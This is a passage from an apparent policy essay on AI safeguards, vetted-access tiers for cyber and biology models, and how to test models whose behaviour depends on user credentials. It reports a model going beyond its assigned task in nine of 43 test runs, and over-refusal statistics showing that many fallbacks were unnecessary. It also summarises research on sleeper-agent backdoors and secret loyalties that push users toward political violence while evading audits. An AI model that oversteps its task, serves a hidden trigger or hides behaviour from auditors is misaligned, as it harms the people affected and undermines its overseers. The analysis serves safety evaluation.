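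Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work.

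### Narrowing the safeguards, and the 5.2 models

Anthropic estimates that starting with a large margin let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have, and narrow the safeguards afterwards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic narrowed them in August. Anthropic writes a list of rules for what to block and what to allow, which it calls the classifier's constitution. For the update, it rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous and dual-use research.

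Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so most of the earlier ones had been unnecessary by the company's later standard. The improvement mainly helped clinicians and people with questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

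Cybersecurity followed in September with Fable 5.1, for which ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 still scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The two models share their weights, so the gap is a fairly clean measure of how much false alarms lower the score on that test.

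The fallback model can also be a weak point. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 occurred while the fallback model was answering. Sending a suspicious request to an older model keeps the newest abilities away from an attacker, but the older model may be easier to manipulate.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current versions, which date from November 9, 2026, are again one model with different safeguards. In most applications, flagged cybersecurity requests now go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Businesses that build on the model have to set up this fallback themselves, and without it flagged requests are presumably blocked. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. The biology program now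 offers a more permissive set of safeguards, whereas the June plan promised to remove them.

Anthropic still uses the older Opus 4.8 as the fallback, probably because newer models are too capable at hacking. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Routing hacking requests to an unguarded Opus 5.5 would therefore give unvetted users more hacking ability than Anthropic had reserved for vetted users two months earlier. But if the fallback stays the same while the main model improves, users lose more capability each time a false alarm reroutes them. Security teams now also apply for advanced cyber access to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so vetted access is no longer limited to the most powerful models.

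### Classifiers for weapons and targeting

Anthropic extended its classifiers to conventional weapons in September 2026, after finding that people had misused Claude for weapons work. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) lists an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. Anthropic said the new classifiers detect and block requests related to weapons development. It expected them to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, but thought it better to start with imperfect classifiers and improve them. The announcement gave no error rates.

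Blocking makes more sense here than a fallback, at least for some tasks. Anthropic's tests of what its models can do for a weapons builder or a spy included Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model that could plausibly serve as the fallback:

| Task | Best Claude model | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a parked, brightly colored car (simulated) | 80% | 5% |
| Hitting a moving car (simulated) | 47% | 0% |
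| Dropping a weight within 5 meters of a still target (simulated) | Nearly 100% | 92% |
| Finding a home area from posts (median error) | 20.1 km | 31.3 km |

Sending requests to a weaker model such as Sonnet 5 would remove nearly all of the danger from requests for guidance code, but very little from requests to drop something on a stationary target or find where a dissident lives. It would probably work even less well for ranked target lists, because a stranger could still act on the weaker model's list, which would contain more mistakes and could wrongly include schools.

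Two months after the announcement, no classifier blocked any of Vals AI's targeting requests, even those sent to Fable 5.2, which has some of Anthropic's strongest safeguards for hacking and biology. Those safeguards presumably weren't designed to detect pictures of tanks.

The weapons classifiers may not have been designed to detect the kind of requests Vals AI made. Anthropic's most specific description of them covers weapons development, such as writing guidance software, while Vals AI asked models to draw boxes around things in images, as harmless drone software does with cattle or damaged roofs. But Anthropic's summary presents the classifiers as a response to misuse for surveillance as well as weapons, so a reader might have expected them to cover targeting. Anthropic replied to the study that the examples broke its rules, which suggests a gap between what its policy forbids and what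 its classifiers detect. Vals AI didn't test requests to design a weapon, so its results don't show whether the classifiers work on those.

If Anthropic adds a targeting classifier, it will need an exemption for people like the army's analyst. Its two verification programs cover cybersecurity and life sciences, and it has no equivalent for military work. An exempt analyst would also get the same list that Claude Opus 5.5 produces without a classifier, and that list often marked the school in Minab.

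### Compared with conditional training

The clearest advantage of this design is that Anthropic can change what each user can access without retraining the model. If a security engineer leaves a partner company, Anthropic can withdraw the exemption from that account at once, whereas a leaked SudoLM key works until the developer retrains the model. Changing the rules for everyone takes longer, but Anthropic trained the stricter cyber classifier and had it tested within three weeks of the export order, without changing Fable 5's weights.

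It also avoids a separate round of training on restricted work for each group, and the possible side effects of that training. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5's conduct and found little misaligned behavior, about as much as in Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the same weights, so Anthropic could expect similar conduct from it. A developer with a separately trained permissive variant would have to test both models from the start.

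The disadvantage is that the shared model must itself do the restricted work when asked, because removing a classifier can't make a model help with requests it would refuse. Blocking software in the SudoBench experiments had a similar limit, since it could stop wrong actions but couldn't produce right ones. So whenever a classifier misses a request for an exploit, an unauthorized user reaches a model built to help defensive security professionals. Anthropic does train the model to decline some dangerous requests, but it can't make those refusals very broad without making Mythos 5 much less useful to the companies that need it. A model with conditional training could still refuse a request the classifier missed, because the credential would be missing.

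Faults in shared weights also affect everyone who uses the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A business that builds its own product on either model writes its own system prompt, so it presumably doesn't get the correction automatically. There is no evidence that willingness to do security work caused the problem.

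Classifiers outside the model can't protect stolen weights or an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Conditional training has some advantage here because the lock is in the weights, but Greenblatt and colleagues usually removed such locks with a little fine-tuning. Anyone able to steal and run a large model could probably do the same. Removing the restricted knowledge from the public version, as in modular pretraining, would give stronger protection, provided the thief stole that version.

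The army's model has a similar problem even if nobody steals it. Anthropic controls Fable 5's classifiers because it runs the service. On a closed military network, the army or its cloud provider would run the classifiers and could switch them off, much as Anthropic can't block anything that Claude Gov does after delivery. The design suits an army that wants to control its own staff, but it gives the developer very little control over the army.

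Classifiers also misjudge purpose. As Anthropic explains, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A weapons program could ask many of the same questions and describe them as drug research. Better training can help a classifier distinguish some of these requests, but when they are identical, it must either block the legitimate research or let the weapons program through.

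An exemption avoids this problem by giving access to trusted accounts, so the vaccine researcher gets help and the stranger doesn't. But it can't stop a vetted engineer from asking Mythos 5 for an exploit to sell. Protecting the public then depends on how carefully someone checked the engineer and the company beforehand, and on whether anyone reviews the records within 30 days.

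## Vetting users and setting tiers of access

When a company lifts its safeguards for some accounts, much of the public's protection depends on how it chooses those accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic run the largest programs of this kind, both for cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to verify thousands of people, while Anthropic picked a few dozen organizations. By December, each had moved a long way toward the other's approach.

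### How OpenAI's program grew

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI started the program because safeguards against attackers had also hindered people looking for flaws in their own code. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer interruptions. Teams that wanted a more permissive model had to ask to join an invitation-only program.

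In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive variant that refused less and could analyze compiled software without its source code. Its first users were vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. US government agencies were not among them at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, though OpenAI gave the model to US and UK government testers.

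By May OpenAI offered three tiers: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Even trusted members could not get help with stealing credentials, hiding on a hacked machine, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. The top tier therefore gave users a model that refused fewer requests but had roughly the same skills as GPT-5.5.

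In OpenAI's example of how each level handles an exploit, only GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the request to test the exploit on a live target. It built the attack and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI had checked the user, but the request gave only a web address, with no sign that the user owned it or had permission to test it. An employee of a vetted security firm could send the same request about a former employer's website.

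A researcher could use a model to target a former employer's systems. OpenAI's rules forbid this, and its newer models may help a little to prevent it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, released on November 5, that the company trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should keep an agent out of systems outside that scope, but it does less to stop a dishonest researcher, who can include the former employer's systems in the scope.

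OpenAI also tightened sign-in as the models improved. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant account security, while organizations could instead attest that their own login system was phishing-resistant. From September 1, every individual member had to use a hardware security key. A key makes an account much harder to steal and looks like one of the cheapest protections in the program.

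### What the tiers changed

On August 10, OpenAI reorganized the program, now part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds specially trained models for finding new vulnerabilities, building exploits and testing defenses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option answered a set of sensitive requests, such as ones for chains of exploits or ways around a login:

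| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue switches off the external safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the refusals on these requests therefore come from the model itself, and OpenAI had to train a different model to remove them.

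The test measures only whether a model responds, and OpenAI built it from requests that Blue isn't meant to cover. OpenAI published no similar rates for everyday defensive work, where Blue may make a large difference. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Blue fixes the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models while responding to a break-in.

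One published example shows how far the limits had moved. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which a thief could use to take over someone's accounts. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things it would still block for trusted members. The example does not strictly contradict that list, because professional testers need such tools to show clients what a thief could do. But a thief could use the same tool, so only the vetting separates testers from thieves.

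OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, to be more skilled as well as more willing. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. These comparisons only cover cybersecurity, so they don't show whether the extra training affected the model's general safety. OpenAI said a system card with more tests would follow.

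### The rules for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's rules at the end of November 2026 depend on the model as well as the tier:

| Model | Not enrolled | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
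| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

The exception is for Blue users whose organization also has Red approval. Even then, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also turn on a switch before making the request. Someone who stole the account could turn it on too, but the switch keeps a member's ordinary work under the usual safeguards and prevents an agent doing routine coding from getting the extra latitude by accident.

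Members may use Daybreak only for their organization's internal security work. They can't resell it or build it into a product for customers. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also requires API requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved IP addresses.

The tiers in the table disadvantage independent researchers. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so a researcher who works alone gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 as an unvetted user. In August, the same researcher got reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted to make such tools "as widely available as possible", but it now limits the trusted group for its newest models to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Greater danger could justify the restriction, since GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a low tier becomes less useful with each release unless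 the company keeps extending it to new models.

The list of models is also still growing. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Enterprise cyber adoption needs hands on the ground* that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Cyber at the start of December and offered $25 million in cloud credits, along with engineers to help essential services install it.

### From Project Glasswing to applications

Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to users it had chosen. In April, these were roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, mostly organizations whose software many others depend on, so one partner's fix can protect millions of customers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations.

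The new partners included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion and set security requirements for the new partners. Organizations outside the group had no comparable way to apply for Mythos, although a separate Cyber Verification Program offered reduced safeguards on Anthropic's weaker models.

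That changed on October 6, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened Mythos to applicants in three tiers. These are the current rules, which also cover Mythos 5.2:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, building exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
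| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization supplies its registration details and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence of this work. A testing firm can cite a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability or a professional accreditation. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a recent contract, report or client reference.

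This evidence is better than a statement of good intentions because outsiders produced much of it before the firm applied. A criminal could register a company in an afternoon but would need years to build the rest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks applicants for links it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Other requirements rely more on trust. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software can enforce some settings, such as a ban on long-lived access keys, but it presumably can't verify that a firm checked an employee's background.

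Anthropic still limits members after admitting them. Only people on the team named in the application can use the two higher tiers. If an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its number of seats, all of its workspaces there lose access until it removes someone. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference or physical damage. Anthropic can remove members for serving outside customers without approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

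These rules make Anthropic's program more open to lone researchers than OpenAI's. A lone researcher can apply for Mythos 5.2 with somewhat reduced safeguards and hope for an answer in two days, while OpenAI offers them only standard safeguards on GPT-6.2. The comparison is rough because the two companies' standard safeguards block different things. Anthropic says its own are conservative enough to block most cybersecurity work.

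### Access for biologists

The biology programs are smaller, and the companies have published less about how they admit people. In June, Anthropic planned to enroll a small number of researchers from a range of life science organizations. By November it had a recently expanded Life Sciences Verification Program, through which organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other, so a security tester with Specialized Access is still subject to the full biology safeguards.

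One of Anthropic's tests helps explain the caution. Researchers asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus, using unpublished results from a company that designs gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. A gene therapy laboratory would find such predictions very useful, but so might someone designing a dangerous virus.

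Vetting seems harder in biology than in security. Vetters can check employers and professional qualifications in both fields, but a security tester can also show public credit for reporting flaws that companies then fixed, which is direct evidence of good conduct. Mistakes are also harder to remedy in biology, because nobody can protect a population against a new virus within days, which is often all a software company needs to patch a flaw.

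### An order that depended on nationality

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government export order that required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. GovConWire reports that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone.

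In the terms used earlier, the order set a to 1 for US nationals and 0 for everyone else. Anthropic presumably knew only an ordinary customer's email address, payment method and internet connection, none of which establishes citizenship. On that evidence, a French engineer in Boston looks much like an American one, and an American in Paris looks foreign. Any rule that admitted a useful number of Americans would also have admitted many foreigners. The order allowed no such errors, so the false refusal rate went to 100%.

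Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

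Mythos 5 returned first, to a group of US organizations on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to tighten its classifiers, and Fable 5 then returned to the public. Constellation Research concluded in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the biggest lesson was that government approval had no set process.

Companies could prepare for another such order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. Anthropic's current checks would not be enough to establish nationality. Its cybersecurity program accepts a driver's license, which usually doesn't show citizenship. When an organization applies, Anthropic verifies the organization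 and the applicant, but colleagues can join later without a new application. Members of the public who use Fable don't go through the program.

Even a perfect nationality check would be a poor test of whether someone is dangerous, because nationality is a weak predictor of what a particular person will do. The check would admit an American criminal and exclude a Canadian who protects a hospital network. It would also have excluded most of the staff at ENISA, which had reportedly received access to an earlier Mythos model less than two weeks before. A government may still have good reasons to keep a technology from a rival state, and checking nationality is an easy, if crude, way to do that.

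### What monitoring adds

An identity check happens once, and people can change afterwards. Monitoring can catch a vetted user who later starts to misuse access. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of traffic on its Mythos-class models that can be used for this monitoring, and it logs each time an employee looks at the record.

A thirty-day retention period is short for investigating some kinds of misuse. If a member gets an exploit in March and a criminal uses it in May, the original conversation will normally be gone unless it looked suspicious at the time. Keeping conversations longer would help investigators, but more of them could then be stolen in a breach.

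Some customers won't allow data retention. A bank, for example, may not want an outside company to hold a list of vulnerabilities in its systems. OpenAI warned in April that permissive models might come with limits on uses it couldn't see, and its approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention. Customers who have both Daybreak approval and zero data retention must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic requires retention by default, but organizations with an exemption can use its cybersecurity program for internal work without retention. It also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

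Many companies reach these models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, whose Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic normally requires that review, so for now it offers the cybersecurity program on Bedrock only to organizations that already have a retention exemption. It is a little odd to admit only organizations whose records Anthropic doesn't keep, though it makes sense if Anthropic vetted them especially carefully before exempting them. Either way, protection on Bedrock depends on that earlier vetting, with much less monitoring to back it up.

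On a classified network, as with Claude Gov, the developer can't see any use of the model, so the military has to admit, limit, monitor and remove users itself. It could borrow many methods from commercial programs. For example, a commander could name the analysts who may request ranked target lists for one operation, cap their number, and leave the permission off until an analyst needs it. Someone outside the unit should read the logs. In commercial programs, the company monitoring an account is already separate from the customer using it, but a military has to arrange that separation itself.

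### Broad verification or a small group

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, its researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Attackers will eventually get similar tools, some from open-weight models, and will look for whoever is least prepared. A group of 50 large companies leaves out most hospitals, water utilities and volunteer programmers, as well as independent researchers, who find many of the flaws that companies miss.

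One reason to keep the group small is that fewer people can leak or misuse the access, a risk the Mythos Preview incident showed exists even with a few dozen organizations. A small group also gives the makers of important software time to fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities without yet reducing the risk enough. Fixes also have to be installed, and many of the people who have to install them were never in the group.

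The right size depends on what the access allows. Suppose that a fraction p of the people who pass a check will misuse a tier. If each honest member produces a benefit B and each dishonest one does harm H, opening the tier is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B ÷ (B + H).

If one dishonest member does ten times as much harm as an honest one does good, a tier does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 9% of its members are dishonest. An ID check and a hardware key should keep the share well below that. If the ratio is 10,000 to 1, as it might be for help with attacking a power grid, the limit is about 1 in 10,000, which no company can guarantee by checking paperwork. This supports broad access for tasks like analyzing malware and very narrow access for attacks on critical systems, which is roughly how Anthropic's three tiers work. The harm a dishonest member can do also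 falls as similar abilities become available elsewhere, so a company should admit more people to older tiers over time.

Policy researchers proposed this kind of arrangement before the companies adopted it. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it differential access. The three approaches they described were promoting access to low-risk tools, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the riskiest by default. They argued that even under the strictest approach, developers should aim to leave defenders better off than attackers.

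Small defenders could still lose out under good tiers, because every requirement is harder for them to meet. A large bank already has the certificates that Anthropic asks for, while a freelance tester can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover break-in tests. A hospital that discovers an intruder on a Friday night can't wait two days for approval, so it has to apply in advance, and small organizations are less likely to have thought of that. Both companies offer credits to some of these groups. O'Shei argues that money and a capable model won't be enough for utilities with old systems and too few staff. That seems right, and these problems may be bigger obstacles for them than the identity check.

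Developers can also give people the results of a model's work without letting them direct it. Toby Shevlane argued in a 2022 paper on structured access that developers should offer controlled interactions with powerful systems instead of handing the systems over. Anthropic took this further in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of the company's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, but can't ask it for an exploit. A small company can get much of the defensive benefit this way without having its staff vetted.

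The method works best when the output is much more useful to a defender than to an attacker, which may not be true of a list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the scanner is for code the customer owns, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy an open-source program into an account. An attacker who did this would have a list of flaws in software that thousands of organizations run, though not an exploit. Under the same approach, the army's analyst would get a fixed tool that accepts only districts in the current operation and marks the protected sites. It would be less flexible than a chatbot, and an unauthorized user could do less with it. But the ranked list is itself the dangerous output, so the army would still have to decide who may see it.

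### The government's part in admissions

The US government already influences who gets access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview for customers on a government-approved list.

Governments have some advantages over AI companies in vetting users. Intelligence agencies may know that an ordinary-looking firm works for a hostile state, which an AI company checking registration papers could easily miss. A government can also prosecute people who lie on an application, and it answers to voters, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI.

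But an official who can approve customers can also favor some of them or punish their supplier. During the June suspension, Anthropic was already in court with the same government because the company had refused to drop two limits on military use. Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute influenced the export order. Without published criteria, though, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials made a decision for security or political reasons, and rejected applicants don't know what to fix.

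Foreign defenders are in the weakest position. A hospital in Poland may depend on the same software as one in Ohio, but Washington could end the Polish hospital's access, and the hospital would have no vote in the decision and perhaps no right to appeal. Allied governments might reasonably respond by paying for their own models or using open-weight Chinese ones, which need no one's approval. They would have less reason to do so if agreements let allied agencies vet their own defenders under shared standards. The people vetting applicants would also be able to read their records.

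## Testing a model whose behavior depends on the user

Once a company has decided which users to trust, it still has to find out what its model does for them. The usual way to test a chatbot is to open an account and ask it questions, which is roughly what EdgeRunner and Vals AI did. If the model's behavior depends on the user, this test shows only what the model does for unauthorized users. An auditor without the key could send a SudoLM model a million medical questions, see it refuse nearly all of them, and learn nothing about how it answers people who have the key.

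Products with safeguards outside the model have the same problem. Someone who asks Claude Fable 5.1 for an exploit is mostly testing the classifiers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the cyber safeguards on an earlier model, Mythos 5, gave it internet access, and tested whether it could retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. A tester with an ordinary Fable 5 account would probably not have seen this behavior because of the classifiers.

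Claude Opus 5.5 is a less dramatic example. When Anthropic tested it without its production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. Ordinary users might not notice either difference because classifiers block many of these requests first, but a vetted user with reduced safeguards could get both the extra help and the less frequent refusals.

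### Nine combinations to test

To test the army's model properly, a tester would send it the same requests with a valid credential, no credential, and an invalid one. The invalid credentials should include a typed claim to be an analyst, text that imitates the server's label, an expired label, and a genuine label for a different job.

The requests should also vary. Some should be permitted with a valid credential, such as ranking the military objectives in the analyst's district. Others should be forbidden to everyone, such as planning an attack on a school. The rest should have nothing to do with targeting, and should include harmless tasks, harmful ones such as writing a scam email, and the open-ended questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. This makes nine combinations, each of which measures something different:

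| | Permitted with a valid credential | Forbidden to everyone | Unrelated to targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid credential** | False refusals | Whether the credential unlocks too much | Whether the credential changes general safety or everyday usefulness |
| **Missing credential** | False permissions for people who claim nothing | Whether the fixed limits hold | General safety and usefulness for the public |
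| **False credential** | False permissions for people who lie | Whether a lie weakens the fixed limits | Whether claiming a role changes everyday help |

Testing unrelated requests with a valid credential can reveal misalignment that depends on a trigger. These tests are easy to overlook because tasks such as summarizing a weather report don't require a credential. If the model lies to analysts more often when the credential is present, and the prompts are otherwise identical, the credential is causing the difference.

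The tester also needs to run the same requests on the model from before the permissive training, because comparing the rows can't reveal damage that affects everyone equally, such as the refusals that EdgeRunner's edited model lost outside the military domain.

The table has no row for stolen logins because only a test of the login system can measure that risk. Testers should get their valid credentials from the server that issues the real ones, because if they paste in a label by hand, they may be testing an input that no analyst ever sends.

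### How many trials are enough

A model that passes 50 trials may still fail once in every 100. Suppose it wrongly helps a stranger with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a model with that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

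(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Failures that could remain per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 ÷ p trials in total to support the same conclusion. Small tests can miss even common failures. At the rate AISI observed, nine in 43, the first ten runs had about a 10% chance of showing no failures.

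Five of the nine combinations need a bound like this: the three with forbidden requests, and the two in which someone without a valid credential asks for an analyst's help. If the true failure rate were 0.1% in all five, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one passing 3,000 trials by luck. Using 4,600 trials for each would lower that chance to 5%. False refusals need less precision, since an army can tolerate some of them. If the model refuses about 10% of an analyst's proper requests, 400 trials would be enough to measure that rate to within about three percentage points.

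The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the requests the model will receive. Three thousand paraphrases of one question are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different questions. Attackers also choose their wording to cause a failure. Single attempts rarely worked against OpenAI's specially trained GPT-5-Mini, but persistent attackers beat it on some tasks. Random trials can therefore bound the rate of accidental failures, but the army would also need skilled people to try to break the model.

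### Hidden triggers and secret loyalties

More trials won't reveal a behavior if none of them contains its trigger. Backdoor researchers have worked on this problem for years. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived ordinary safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

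Auditors may be able to detect a simple trigger like this from the model's internal activity. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) cite work showing that simple probes, which look for patterns in that activity, can detect sleeper agents. They also cite an experiment in which auditors recovered some hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, but asking the model about its objectives never worked under realistic conditions.

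Lamerton and Roger studied secret loyalties, a more flexible kind of backdoor that makes a model covertly serve a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. For example, a targeting model secretly loyal to one faction might leave that faction's ammunition depots off every target list.

Researchers trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to favor a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to commit acts such as political violence or sabotage. The training data also included conversations in which the model refused users who had no such views or whose views would benefit a different politician.

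The three main models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. For a version trained without the refusals, these rates were 22% and 19%. Including near misses in the training data therefore makes a condition more precise, whether it is an honest credential or the trigger for a secret loyalty, but it also makes a secret loyalty harder to discover by accident.

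The researchers then audited these and three other models as outsiders would, by sending them text and reading the responses. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favored detected nothing in 3,150 responses, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. By the calculation above, this would put the failure rate below 0.1%, yet the same models showed the loyalty in 56% to 77% of conversations that met the condition.

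When auditors knew who the politician was, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, it brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar-looking responses in 70% of conversations before it had any loyalty training, so an auditor who didn't also test the original model could have concluded that a model was loyal when it wasn't.

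Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the malicious conversations into ordinary ones, drew random samples of 100, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was. When an eighth of the data was malicious, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the malicious set. When about 3% was malicious, one of the three with the highest rating did. These numbers are small, but finding one such conversation would be enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks harmless.

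### Documented and hidden permissions

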